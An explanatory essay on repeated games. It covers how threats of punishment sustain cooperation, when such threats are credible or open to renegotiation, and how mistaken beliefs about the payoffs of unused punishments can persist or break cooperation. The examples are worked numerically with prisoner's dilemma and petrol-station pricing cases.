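# Punishments that hold cooperation together without being used, and how wrong payoff estimates set them off

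## Repeated games and the threat behind cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision many times and remember what happened before. Two petrol stations at the same crossroads play such a game when they set their prices each morning. So do two firms in a joint venture, each of which can put its full effort into the shared project or divert some to its own. If they met only once, players like these would often do best by taking advantage of each other. Repetition changes their incentives because a player who cheats today can be punished tomorrow.

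Players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who stops cooperating. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) describes players agreeing on a plan and punishing any player who departs from it. How well the threat works depends on how much that player would lose if punished. If the loss is large enough, nobody departs from the plan, so the punishment is never used.

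### The single round

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round. The stage game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values the result, whether that is money or anything else.

The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested suspects who can each stay silent or betray the other. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

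| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Chassang and Takahashi (2009), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, write the same game with letters. Each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A lone defector gets b, and the other player gets −c. The game is a dilemma as long as b is above 1 (defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating) and c is above 0 (being the only cooperator is worse than mutual defection). They also require b − c to be less than 2, so that the pair earn more by both cooperating than by one exploiting the other. Here b = 2 and c = 1, so the pair earn 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploitation.

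Suppose A and B meet once. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but if they were both cooperating, each could gain 1 by defecting.

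### Histories, strategies and the path of play

When the players repeat the game, each can base his action on what has happened so far. A history is the full list of what every player did in every earlier round, and the simplest theory assumes that everyone sees all of it. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes per round, so after three rounds there are 64 possible histories, and a strategy must give an action for each of them.

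One such rule is grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. If A and B both follow it, they cooperate in every round, so they reach exactly one of the 64 possible histories after three rounds. Game theorists say that this history is on the equilibrium path, or simply on the path. The other 63 are off the path, meaning they occur only if somebody deviates from what the strategies prescribe. The threat consists entirely of grim trigger's instruction to defect after any of those 63 histories.

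As in a one-shot game, strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no player could raise his total payoff by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Ali (2011), in the graduate lecture notes *Notes for Economics 200c*, warns that this test is lenient because it allows irrational behaviour in situations that never arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. Economists usually apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires players' strategies to be best replies to each other after every history.

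### The weight of the future

The threat of future punishment deters only players who care about future payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.6, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.6 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 0.36.

Ali gives two readings of δ, as impatience or as doubt about whether there will be another round. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) adopts the second, so the interaction continues after each round with probability δ. A δ of 0.6 then describes a rather short relationship, since the players can expect 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds in all, counting the present one. More importantly, they never know whether a round is the last.

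If the players knew which round was the last, the threat would stop working. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed and known number of rounds, both players defect in the final round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ray (2006) concludes in *Repeated Games* that permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

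Ray also shows that cooperation can hold in a game with a known end, using an example with only two rounds. He adds a third action to the dilemma, so that the stage game has two Nash equilibria, one that gives each player 4 and one that gives each player 1. In the first round, the players can get 5 each by cooperating, and a player who cheats would get 6. They agree to play the equilibrium worth 4 in the second round if both cooperated, and the equilibrium worth 1 if not. Cooperating is worth 5 + 4δ and cheating is worth 6 + δ, so cooperation holds whenever δ is at least 1/3. The players need both a good future and a bad one that they would actually go through with, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round has only the bad one.

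Real people don't seem to follow this argument strictly. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that both anecdotal and experimental evidence suggests people cooperate in long but finite games. They discuss an explanation other theorists had recently proposed: if a player thinks there is even a small chance that his opponent would retaliate even when doing so hurts the opponent himself, an ordinary opponent has a reason to keep up that reputation.

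### When grim trigger deters

If the game has no known last round and both players follow grim trigger, we can work out in a few lines of algebra whether either player gains by deviating.

A player who cooperates for ever gets 1 in every round. Call the total value of this stream V. It consists of 1 now plus the same stream starting one round later, which is worth δV today. So V = 1 + δV, and therefore

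V = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets b in that round. The other player then defects in every later round, and the best reply is to defect as well, which yields 0, so the defector's total payoff is b.

Cooperating is at least as good as deviating when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ b. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives the grim-trigger condition, in the form in which Chassang and Takahashi state it:

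δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1.

The right-hand side is the gain from deviating, which is receiving b instead of 1 for a single round. The left-hand side is the loss from punishment, which is 1 in every later round, discounted to today. A punishment is sufficient if the deviator loses at least as much as he gained.

With b = 2 and δ = 0.6, the discounted loss is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the gain is 1. Cooperating for ever is worth 2.5 in total, while defecting and taking the punishment is worth 2. The difference of 0.5 is the slack, the amount by which the loss exceeds the gain. Delaying the defection does not help, because a player who plans to defect in round ten will face the same comparison then.

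Solved for δ, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − 1/b, which for b = 2 means a discount factor of at least 1/2. This threshold is the critical discount factor, and *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a line of theoretical work that uses changes in it to predict when people will cooperate. In Maor and Solan's version of the dilemma, a player also gains 1 by cheating but loses 2 instead of 1 in each round of punishment, so the threshold falls to 1/3.

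The slack depends heavily on patience, δ. In the standing game it is zero at δ = 0.5, 0.5 at δ = 0.6, and 8 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.4 it is negative, about −0.33, and grim trigger no longer deters defection.

The condition does not include the loss c, which falls on a player who cooperates while the other defects, as Chassang and Takahashi note. It drops out because each player is certain of what the other will do. A player who sticks to the plan expects the other to cooperate too, and a player who deviates expects to be the one defecting, so neither considers the possibility of cooperating alone.

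That is partly a feature of grim trigger. Under tit for tat, where each player copies the other's previous move, a deviator can restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of retaliation. In that round he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 that is worth 1.2 today. Deviating gains him 1, so the slack is only 0.2, and here c does enter the calculation. Grim trigger is the usual benchmark because no other strategy in the prisoner's dilemma gives a player a stronger reason to cooperate with a cooperating partner.

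### The same sums at the petrol pump

Ray gives an example closer to ordinary commerce, in which several firms sell an identical product and whichever posts the lowest price serves the whole market. In a single round, the firms undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. In the repeated game, they can all post the same high price and threaten to return to zero-profit prices forever if anyone undercuts it.

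If n firms all keep the high price, each earns 1/n of the total profit per round. A firm that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. In multiples of one round's total profit, keeping the high price is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 1, so the high price holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Two petrol stations need a discount factor of 1/2, the same as in the standing prisoner's dilemma, and ten firms need 0.9.

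The condition is the same for any price between cost and the monopoly price (the one a single seller would choose), because raising the price increases the temptation and the punishment in the same proportion. Firms can also sustain prices above the monopoly price, but they need more patience to do so. The calculation doesn't determine which of these prices the firms will settle on.

### The folk theorem

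This abundance is general, but stating the general result requires a measure of how severely a group can punish one of its members. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on him when he replies as well as he can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst B can do to A is defect. A's best reply is also to defect, which gives A a payoff of 0, and no strategy of B's can push A's average below that.

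According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than his minimax value. Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them on average by mixing outcomes in the table. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin prove the basic version in a few lines. Everyone follows the agreed plan, and if one player deviates, the others hold him to his minimax value from then on. If the players value the future enough, the expected loss from this punishment outweighs any short-term gain from deviating.

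The plan need not be fair. Suppose A and B roll a die in public before each round. On one to four both cooperate, and on five or six A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4/3 per round and B averages 1/3. B accepts this because permanent mutual defection would give him 0, but he must be more patient than under equal cooperation. On a five or six he could save himself 1 by defecting, and each later round of the plan is worth an average of only 1/3 to him, so he cooperates only if δ is at least 3/4. At δ = 0.6, equal cooperation holds but this plan fails.

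Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, supplied the version that economists use most in applications. After a deviation, his players return to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and stay there. They need no extra incentive to punish, because each player's part in the punishment is already a best reply. Fudenberg and Maskin add that Friedman claimed only a Nash equilibrium, although his strategies also satisfy the stricter requirement of subgame perfection.

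Friedman's threat is simple, but it supports only payoffs above those of the stage game's Nash equilibrium. This is no limitation in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection already gives each player his minimax value of 0. In other games, the Nash payoff can be well above the minimax value. Ray uses an example from the economist Dilip Abreu in which two firms choose low, medium or high output. Both earn 10 if both keep output low. In the Nash equilibrium both choose medium and earn 7, but a rival can hold a firm down to 0 by flooding the market. A firm that cheats on the low-output agreement earns 15 once. Returning to the Nash equilibrium then costs that firm 3 per round, which deters cheating only if δ is at least 5/8, slightly more than the 0.6 required in the standing game. Holding the firm to 0 would cost it 10 per round, but the rival might be unwilling to do this, because flooding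 the market leaves the rival with less than it earned under the agreement.

Ray considers the theorem a negative result. Economists took up repeated games to explain why self-interested players cooperate, but ended up "explaining too much", including outcomes worse than the players would get without any threats. Ali disagrees with those who therefore leave repetition out of their models. He argues that if people do meet repeatedly, a unique prediction that depends on ignoring this deserves little trust, and that it is better to find principled ways to choose among the equilibria. On either view, even among patient enough players, which arrangement results depends on what they expect of each other, especially what each expects to happen after a breach.

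### Payoffs that nobody receives

When A and B cooperate under grim trigger, each collects 1 in every round, and neither ever collects 2, −1 or 0. They keep cooperating because they expect that cheating would yield 2 once and then 0 in every later round. Those zeros are the threat, though they are easy to overlook because they drop out of the algebra. A and B may have good grounds for their estimates of these payoffs, but their own cooperation only confirms that cooperating yields 1.

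The textbook equilibrium assumes that the players know the game. Maor and Solan make this assumption explicit for the discount factor, noting that when both discount factors are common knowledge, each player knows how much the other stands to lose and therefore whether the other will be willing to cooperate. A petrol station owner can read off his books what today's price brings in, but he has to estimate what a price war would cost him, what it would cost the station across the road, and what that station's owner believes about both figures. As long as the threat of a price war prevents one, he can't check these estimates against what happens in an actual price war. This leaves open how wrong they can be before cooperation fails.

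## Why a punishment must be credible

Under grim trigger, punishing is easy, because defecting is the best reply to a player who defects. Many other punishments are harder on the punisher. A petrol station owner could respond to a rival's price cut by selling below cost. This would hurt the rival more than ordinary competition does, but the owner would lose money on every litre, so the rival has to judge whether the owner would really do it.

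We can add a third action, called harm, to the standing prisoner's dilemma. A player who uses harm gets −2 whatever the other player does. The best reply to harm is to defect, which gets −1, while any other reply gets −2.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −2, −2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −2 |
| **A harms** | −2, −2 | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |

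No player would choose harm in a single round, because defecting always yields at least 1 more than harming, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game. But each player can now force the other's payoff down to −1, which lowers the minimax value from 0 to −1.

### An equilibrium that rests on an empty threat

Suppose A and B cooperate, and each threatens to use harm forever if the other defects. A player who defects will then keep defecting, since no other action does better against harm. At δ = 0.4, cooperating forever is worth 1/0.6 = 1.67. Defecting yields 2 once and −1 in every later round, for a total of 2 − 0.4/0.6 = 1.33. Neither player gains by defecting, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though the discount factor is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

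Suppose A defects anyway. If B carries out the threat, he gets −2 in every round from then on, a total of −3.33. If he defects instead, he gets 0. He can't undo A's defection, and A's later play will be the same either way, so B has no reason to carry out the threat. If A works this out in advance, the threat won't stop him.

The Nash test doesn't rule out punishments that aren't credible. As long as A cooperates, B never has to act on his intention to harm A, so B can't raise his payoff by dropping it. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the short proof of the folk theorem has the same weakness, because the other players may not find it in their interest to hold a deviator to his minimax value forever.

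### Subgame perfection and how to test for it

The standard remedy is subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is the part of a game that remains after a given history. In a repeated game, the subgame that starts with any new round looks like the whole game, because the same rounds lie ahead and the players can't change what they have already earned. A punishment is therefore credible when the play that follows a breach is itself an equilibrium of the repeated game.

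Checking this directly would mean considering infinitely many alternative strategies after each of infinitely many histories. The one-shot deviation principle allows a simpler check. In a repeated game with discounting, strategies are subgame-perfect if, after every history, no player can gain by departing from his strategy for a single round and then returning to it. If some longer departure did pay, a departure of finite length would pay too, because discounting gives distant rounds little weight. But if no single-round departure brings a gain, the player does at least as well by following his strategy in the last round of that finite departure. The same argument then applies to the round before, and so on until he is not departing at all, so the finite departure could not have paid.

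Grim trigger has only two kinds of history to check. If nobody has defected, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, and this trade-off gives the condition from the previous section. If somebody has defected, a player who cooperates for one round gets −1 instead of 0 and changes nothing afterwards. Cooperating then only makes that player worse off, so the threat is credible at any discount factor, even one too low for the threat to deter defection.

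The threat to use harm forever fails the second check, because a punisher who defects for one round instead of using harm gets 0 rather than −2 and loses nothing later.

### Making it worthwhile to punish

Friedman's solution, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the stage game, always passes this test, but it can be too mild. At δ = 0.4, a deviator gains 1 by deviating and loses only 0.67 from permanent mutual defection. To cooperate at this discount factor, A and B need a harsher punishment, so the punisher needs a reason to accept his own loss from carrying it out.

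Players may carry out a punishment because they would be punished for refusing. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, built equilibria on this idea for players who don't discount the future. The other players hold a deviator to his minimax value just long enough to wipe out his gain. If one of them refuses to take part, the rest punish him in the same way, and so on for anyone who refuses to punish him.

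Fudenberg and Maskin show that threatening to punish players who refuse to punish can fail when players discount future payoffs. In their example, a punisher gets −2 in every round in which he holds the other player to 0. The punishment for refusing must therefore last longer than the original one, and the punishment for refusing to carry out that one must last longer still. Since players who discount care little about rounds far in the future, each longer punishment requires a higher discount factor. The required discount factors approach 1, so no player with a discount factor below 1 can meet them all.

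Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the endless sequence in two-player games by having the players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. If either player deviates during those rounds, the count starts again. A player who refuses to minimax the other can't earn more than his own minimax value in that round, and he delays the return to cooperation.

Three or more players may be unable to minimax one another at the same time, so Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward. The others minimax the deviator for a number of rounds, and afterwards every punisher receives a little extra in each round for ever. The total loss from punishing is limited because the punishment ends, while the value of the permanent reward grows without limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1. If the reward is small, however, players may need to be very patient. If each punisher loses 2 a round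 for five rounds and then gains 0.1 a round, the reward alone makes up for the loss only when δ is at least 0.9903.

The construction also requires that the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which it can't. Three players each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they also get 0, and any later reward for them benefits the deviator equally because all three always get the same payoff. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

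### Restarting the punishment

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that if a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain a path of play, the players can sustain it with only one punishment for each player. Whenever a player deviates, the group starts that player's punishment from the beginning, whether he departed from the original plan, from someone else's punishment or from his own. Abreu calls this rule a simple penal code.

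With discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and no credible threat can leave him with less. If nobody deviates, nobody carries out the threat, so the players lose nothing by threatening a player with his worst equilibrium for minor breaches as well as major ones. Restarting the punishment whenever a player resists it also deters him from resisting. He may gain in the current round, but he then has to go through the early, harsh part again.

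When players move in turn within a round, a single punishment per player may no longer be enough. Mailath, Nocke and White's *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2004) gives a two-period example in which the first player can deviate in two ways. The second player can respond immediately to one of them, which lowers his own payoff by 2. In the second period, both players receive the same payoff, between 1 and 5, depending on what they agreed. The immediate response is worthwhile for the second player only if this later payoff is at least 3, but deterring the other deviation requires a payoff of at most 2. The players can meet both conditions only by punishing the two deviations differently.

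### A stick and a carrot

Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) works out the harshest credible punishment that treats all firms alike, in a market where identical firms choose how much to produce. In this stick-and-carrot punishment, the firms produce a punishing output for one round and then return to the most profitable output they can sustain. This is more severe than returning permanently to the stage-game equilibrium. According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), which quotes the paper at length, unequal punishments can be harsher still if the equal one leaves firms with positive payoffs, but they are much harder to characterise. A firm would join in a punishment that hurts it because failing to do so would prolong the punishment and delay the reward, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

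A and B can use the same idea at δ = 0.4. The example is not Abreu's, and its payoffs are invented. A and B cooperate until one of them departs from the plan, which then calls for both to use harm in the next round. If both do, they go back to cooperating. Otherwise, the plan calls for both to use harm again in the following round.

There are two situations to check:

- **When the plan calls for cooperation**, a player who defects gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next round he gets −2 instead of 1. That loss of 3 is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 today, so he is better off cooperating.
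- **When the plan calls for harm**, a player who skips it and defects gets −1 instead of −2, again a gain of 1. The punishment then restarts, so in the next round he gets −2 instead of 1. He again loses 1.2 to gain 1, so he is better off taking part.

By the one-shot deviation principle, these checks are enough to show that the arrangement is subgame-perfect. The slack is 0.2 in both situations. The table compares the arrangement with the two other threats at the same discount factor. Its second column gives the defector's total payoff from the start of the punishment onwards, which must be −0.83 or lower to deter him.

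| Threat | Defector's payoff once punishment starts | Does it deter? | Is it credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 0 | No | Yes |
| The other player harms for ever | −1.67 | Yes | No |
| Both harm once, then cooperate | −1.33 | Yes | Yes |

The empty threat of permanent harm would deter only when δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the stick and carrot, so requiring credibility doesn't raise the patience that cooperation needs in this game. In *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) give conditions under which credible threats can support every Nash equilibrium payoff when the discount factor is above a calculable level.

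### Two estimates instead of one

The players check that a punishment is sufficient by estimating how much a deviator would lose. To check that it is credible, they estimate how much the punisher would lose by taking part and how much he would gain by resuming cooperation. Under grim trigger, they can skip the second calculation as long as they know that defecting is the best reply to defecting. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, they need both calculations.

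The same payoff error can lead us to underestimate how strongly a punishment would deter defection and overestimate players' willingness to carry it out. Suppose that mutual harm gives each player a payoff of −2.5 instead of −2, while the best reply to harm still gives −1. A defector now loses 3.5 in the next round, worth 1.4 today, so the punishment would deter him more strongly if carried out. But a player who skips the punishment gains 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 he loses when it restarts. Neither player would take part, and if both know this, the threat deters nobody. At δ = 0.4, this plan works only if mutual harm gives each player a payoff between about −2.33 and −1.5. Players gain by defecting if the payoff is higher, and by skipping the punishment if it is lower.

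A's decision to cooperate therefore depends partly on B's payoffs. A has to estimate how much punishing him would hurt B and how much B values the cooperation that would follow.

### Would the players agree to forget it?

Subgame perfection rules out only punishments that a player would back out of alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that the players might back out together. After A defects, carrying out the stick and carrot leaves each player with −1.33 in total. Each would get 1.67 if they instead agreed to overlook the defection and keep cooperating, and either could propose this. But if A expects B to agree, the threat of punishment won't deter him from defecting. Grim trigger has the same problem, because permanent mutual defection also hurts both players.

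Farrell and Maskin therefore propose that an equilibrium should also be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that it never leads the players into a situation that is worse for both than another that can arise under the same equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*, independently reached the same idea. They require that the players never jointly want to abandon the plan for an alternative that could itself withstand later deviations and renegotiation. This requirement is easy to define for a game with a known end, but they acknowledge serious conceptual difficulties when the game has none.

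Cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma passes the weak test if the punishment is selective, that is, if it falls on the deviator and rewards the player he wronged. Suppose A has cheated and must now cooperate for a round while B defects. B earns 2 in that round but would earn only 1 by forgiving A, so he refuses any offer to forgive. Farrell and Maskin (1989) confirm, in a short follow-up titled *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Eric van Damme's finding that this punishment sustains cooperation at the same discount factors as before. The ordinary dilemma needs a δ of at least 1/2, however, so the result doesn't help the stick and carrot at 0.4.

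In other games, the objection rules out more outcomes. For two firms that undercut each other's prices, like the petrol stations, Farrell and Maskin calculate that even very patient firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it. Without renegotiation, any positive share would do. They also define a stronger test, which rules out an equilibrium if both players would prefer to switch to a different weakly renegotiation-proof one. When the two firms are patient enough, no equilibrium passes this test. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of when payoffs pass the weak test, using slightly more demanding conditions.

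Some theorists reply that an agreement to forgive is not so easy to reach. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by de Marzo in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain any payoffs above their minimax values. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats a proposal to forget a punishment as a deviation, so the equilibrium can reward the player who receives the proposal. Whether renegotiation undermines a punishment thus depends not only on the payoffs but also on how much force the original agreement keeps after a breach.

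### Credible threats can also enforce misery

A second objection is that credible punishments can hold almost anything in place, including outcomes that everyone hates. In a thought experiment from an online dialogue about the folk theorem, 100 prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100 degrees, and the temperature is the average of all the dials. Every prisoner wants it cooler, but they all keep their dials at 99 because if anyone sets a lower number, everyone sets 100 in the next round and then goes back to 99.

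A prisoner who turns his dial down to 30 lowers the average by 0.69 degrees for one round and makes the next round one degree hotter. If he does it during the punishment, he lowers the average by 0.70 degrees, but the punishment restarts, which again makes the next round one degree hotter. The dialogue assumes infinitely patient prisoners, but the arrangement is subgame-perfect for any discount factor of at least 0.7. It has the same structure as the stick and carrot, with 99 degrees as the carrot.

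One reader of the dialogue replied that the example starts with everyone already in a contrived equilibrium. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect people to end up there. The prisoners must also keep believing that everyone will follow the rule, even just after seeing somebody break it.

The possibility of renegotiation weakens the stick and carrot that keeps the prisoners in the heat, just as it weakens the one that protects cooperation. All 100 prisoners would prefer to skip the punishment round, so the arrangement fails Farrell and Maskin's weak test if one applies the test to a large group. Farrell and Maskin define it for two players and doubt that it is the right concept for more, because smaller groups could strike deals of their own.

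Costly punishment lets some less patient players cooperate when they otherwise couldn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, A and B can cooperate only because they can punish each other this way. But costly punishment also makes it possible for more patient players to get stuck with average payoffs below 0. One character in the dialogue concludes that it is useless because it adds bad equilibria and no good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is true only for infinitely patient players, who could already cooperate without costly punishment.

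### Binding commitments

A player can make a threat credible by leaving himself no choice but to carry it out. The classic example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window makes his threat not to swerve credible. If the other driver doesn't see it, or has just thrown out his own wheel, they crash.

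B could make a similar commitment by installing a device that uses harm in every round after A defects. This makes the otherwise empty threat of permanent harm credible and rules out renegotiation. But if A defects anyway, because he has misjudged the payoffs or doesn't know about the device, neither player can stop the punishment. At δ = 0.9, B then gets a total of −20 from that point on and A gets −10. Under the stick and carrot, the same mistake would lead to one bad round and then renewed cooperation, for a total of 7 each.

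## Why errors about unused punishments go uncorrected

As long as A and B cooperate under grim trigger, they never see what mutual defection pays. If they misjudged the punishment at the start, more rounds of cooperation won't reveal the mistake.

### Beliefs that only have to fit what happens

*Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes this situation by relaxing the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In both kinds of equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs about how the others play. A Nash equilibrium requires those beliefs to be exactly right, while a self-confirming equilibrium requires them to be right only along the path of play. Players may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise, and they may be wrong in different ways. They don't discover these errors because they see only what their opponents did,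 not what they would have done in other situations.

The definition concerns beliefs about other players' behaviour. A mistaken belief about payoffs can persist for the same reason if nobody reaches the situations where those payoffs would arise.

In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) state explicitly their assumption that players in their learning models don't use punishments or rewards to influence what their opponents do later. So to apply self-confirming equilibrium to grim trigger, we can treat a whole relationship as one play of the game and imagine many pairs of petrol stations going through it, each learning from how earlier pairs behaved.

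The 2009 paper also describes which false beliefs, or "superstitions," players can correct by experimenting. Patient players try enough unusual actions to correct false beliefs about play one step off the path, but superstitions about play two or more steps off the path can persist even among very patient players. B's response to A's defection is one step off the path, and what happens to B if he refuses to punish A is two steps off. If the result carries over to penal codes, players are least likely to correct their mistakes about the punishments for refusing to punish.

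### A better estimate can end cooperation

Suppose that A and B have a discount factor of 0.6 and believe that mutual defection gives each of them 0 per round, when it really gives them 0.4. Under permanent mutual defection, a deviator would then lose 0.6 per round, which is worth 0.9 today. That is too little to deter him, because deviating gains him 1. Cooperation lasts anyway, because both players compare the gain of 1 with the loss of 1.5 that they mistakenly expect.

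Now suppose A alone learns the true figure. Defecting is worth 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 to him and cooperating is worth 2.5, so he defects. B gets −1 in that round and 0.4 in each later one, for a total of −0.4 instead of 2.5. A gains 0.1 from his better estimate, and B loses 2.9. If both had known the true figure from the start, they would have defected throughout and each received a total of 1.

The players can't preserve cooperation by threatening something worse, because grim trigger is already the harshest punishment in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff from mutual defection is 0.4, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.625. With a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation depends on both players believing that this payoff is no more than 1/3.

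If both players make the opposite mistake, believing that mutual defection gives each of them 0.4 when it really gives 0, each expects to gain by defecting. They both defect in the first round, get 0, and discover their error.

| | Mutual defection really pays 0 | Mutual defection really pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both believe it pays 0** | They cooperate and get 2.5 each | They cooperate and get 2.5 each, and never find the error |
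| **Both believe it pays 0.4** | They defect, get 0 and find the error | They defect and get 1 each |

Fudenberg and Levine find the same asymmetry in economic policy. If a false belief leads a government to adopt a bad policy, it will see the results and can drop the policy, but if the belief leads it to reject a good one, it never sees what that policy would have done. A and B, though, correct their error late. Under grim trigger, they must now keep defecting, so they benefit from what they have learned only if they agree to start again.

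Players who underestimate a punishment can also go on underestimating it, if they settle on behavior that doesn't involve using it. In the stick and carrot at δ = 0.4, the round of mutual harm pays −2, which is harsh enough to deter defection. Suppose both players think it pays only −1.2. They then value the loss from punishment at 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88, less than the gain of 1 from defecting, and conclude that the threat won't work. They defect in every round and get 0, although they could have had 1.67 each by cooperating. Since they never use mutual harm, they never learn what it pays. They also have no reason to try it, because they estimate that a round of mutual harm followed by permanent cooperation is worth about −0.53, less than the 0 they get by continuing to defect.

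### When the evidence misleads

Players sometimes see a departure from the usual pattern and still draw the wrong lesson. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries can each attract a unit of foreign investment. If a country grants the investor a monopoly, the investment is worth 3 in total, with 1 going to the country and 2 to the investor. If it insists on competition, the total is 4, with 3 going to the country and 1 to the investor. Normally both countries grant monopolies. In 10% of cases, one government refuses, and the investor takes all its money to the other country.

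An international agency that sets policy for both countries studies these cases. It finds that refusing a monopoly leaves a country with nothing, while granting one yields 3.3 on average, so it keeps the monopolies. But the agency has only seen one country refuse at a time. If both refused, the investor would still invest in both, and each country's total would be 4.

Fudenberg and Levine point out that an agency confident of the investor's payoffs could work out how the investor would respond. Likewise, a player can deduce from a rival's payoffs whether the rival would carry out a punishment, but only if he is sure of those payoffs.

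People also seem to learn too little from unexpected moves. In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) asked participants to choose between two pairs of money amounts and then take one amount from the chosen pair. Participants mistakenly chose the pair with the lower maximum 5.73% of the time, and those who did were over 10 percentage points more likely to then take the lower amount. A separate group, paid for accurate predictions, expected a difference in this direction but used only about a ninth of the information in the first mistake. More than one in eight of these predictors consistently gave such mistakes a probability of zero, and this subgroup expected no more errors than usual even when asked to suppose that one had happened. The experiment involved no opponents or punishments, so it is only indirect evidence about how a petrol station owner would interpret a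 rival's unexpected price cut.

### What an outsider can conclude

Historians and political scientists face a similar problem when they study a threat that nobody has carried out. In a chapter on off-the-path behaviour in Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that an unused threat may still be working. An effective threat deters the behaviour it is meant to punish, so we should expect not to see it used.

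Two pairs of petrol stations could charge the same high price every day for years for different reasons. The owners in one pair might fear a price war. In the other pair, customers might be so loyal to their usual station that undercutting would gain either owner almost nothing. An observer couldn't tell from the prices which pair needs the threat of a price war. He would have to ask what would happen if the threat disappeared.

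The stations' cooperation doesn't prove that the threat is sufficient either. In the version of the standing game where mutual defection has a payoff of 0.4, A and B have the same record of cooperation as they would if the payoff were 0. An observer who took that record as proof of a strong punishment would make the same mistake as the players.

### Experimenting to find the true payoffs

Players who know they are uncertain about their payoffs can experiment to learn them. Wiseman (2005), in *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions*, studies players who don't know which of several payoff tables describes their game. For each table, we can choose any target payoffs that are feasible and give every player at least his minimax value. Wiseman shows that if the players are patient enough, see each other's actions and learn about the table from public information, there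 is an equilibrium in which they experiment, learn which table applies and get close to its target payoffs.

*A partial folk theorem for games with private learning* (Wiseman, 2012) relaxes the requirement that all information be public. Each player sees his own payoff, which may vary by chance, and everyone sees a noisy public signal about the payoff table. Very closely correlated private signals about everyone's payoffs can replace the public signal. Players must still see each other's actions and be patient.

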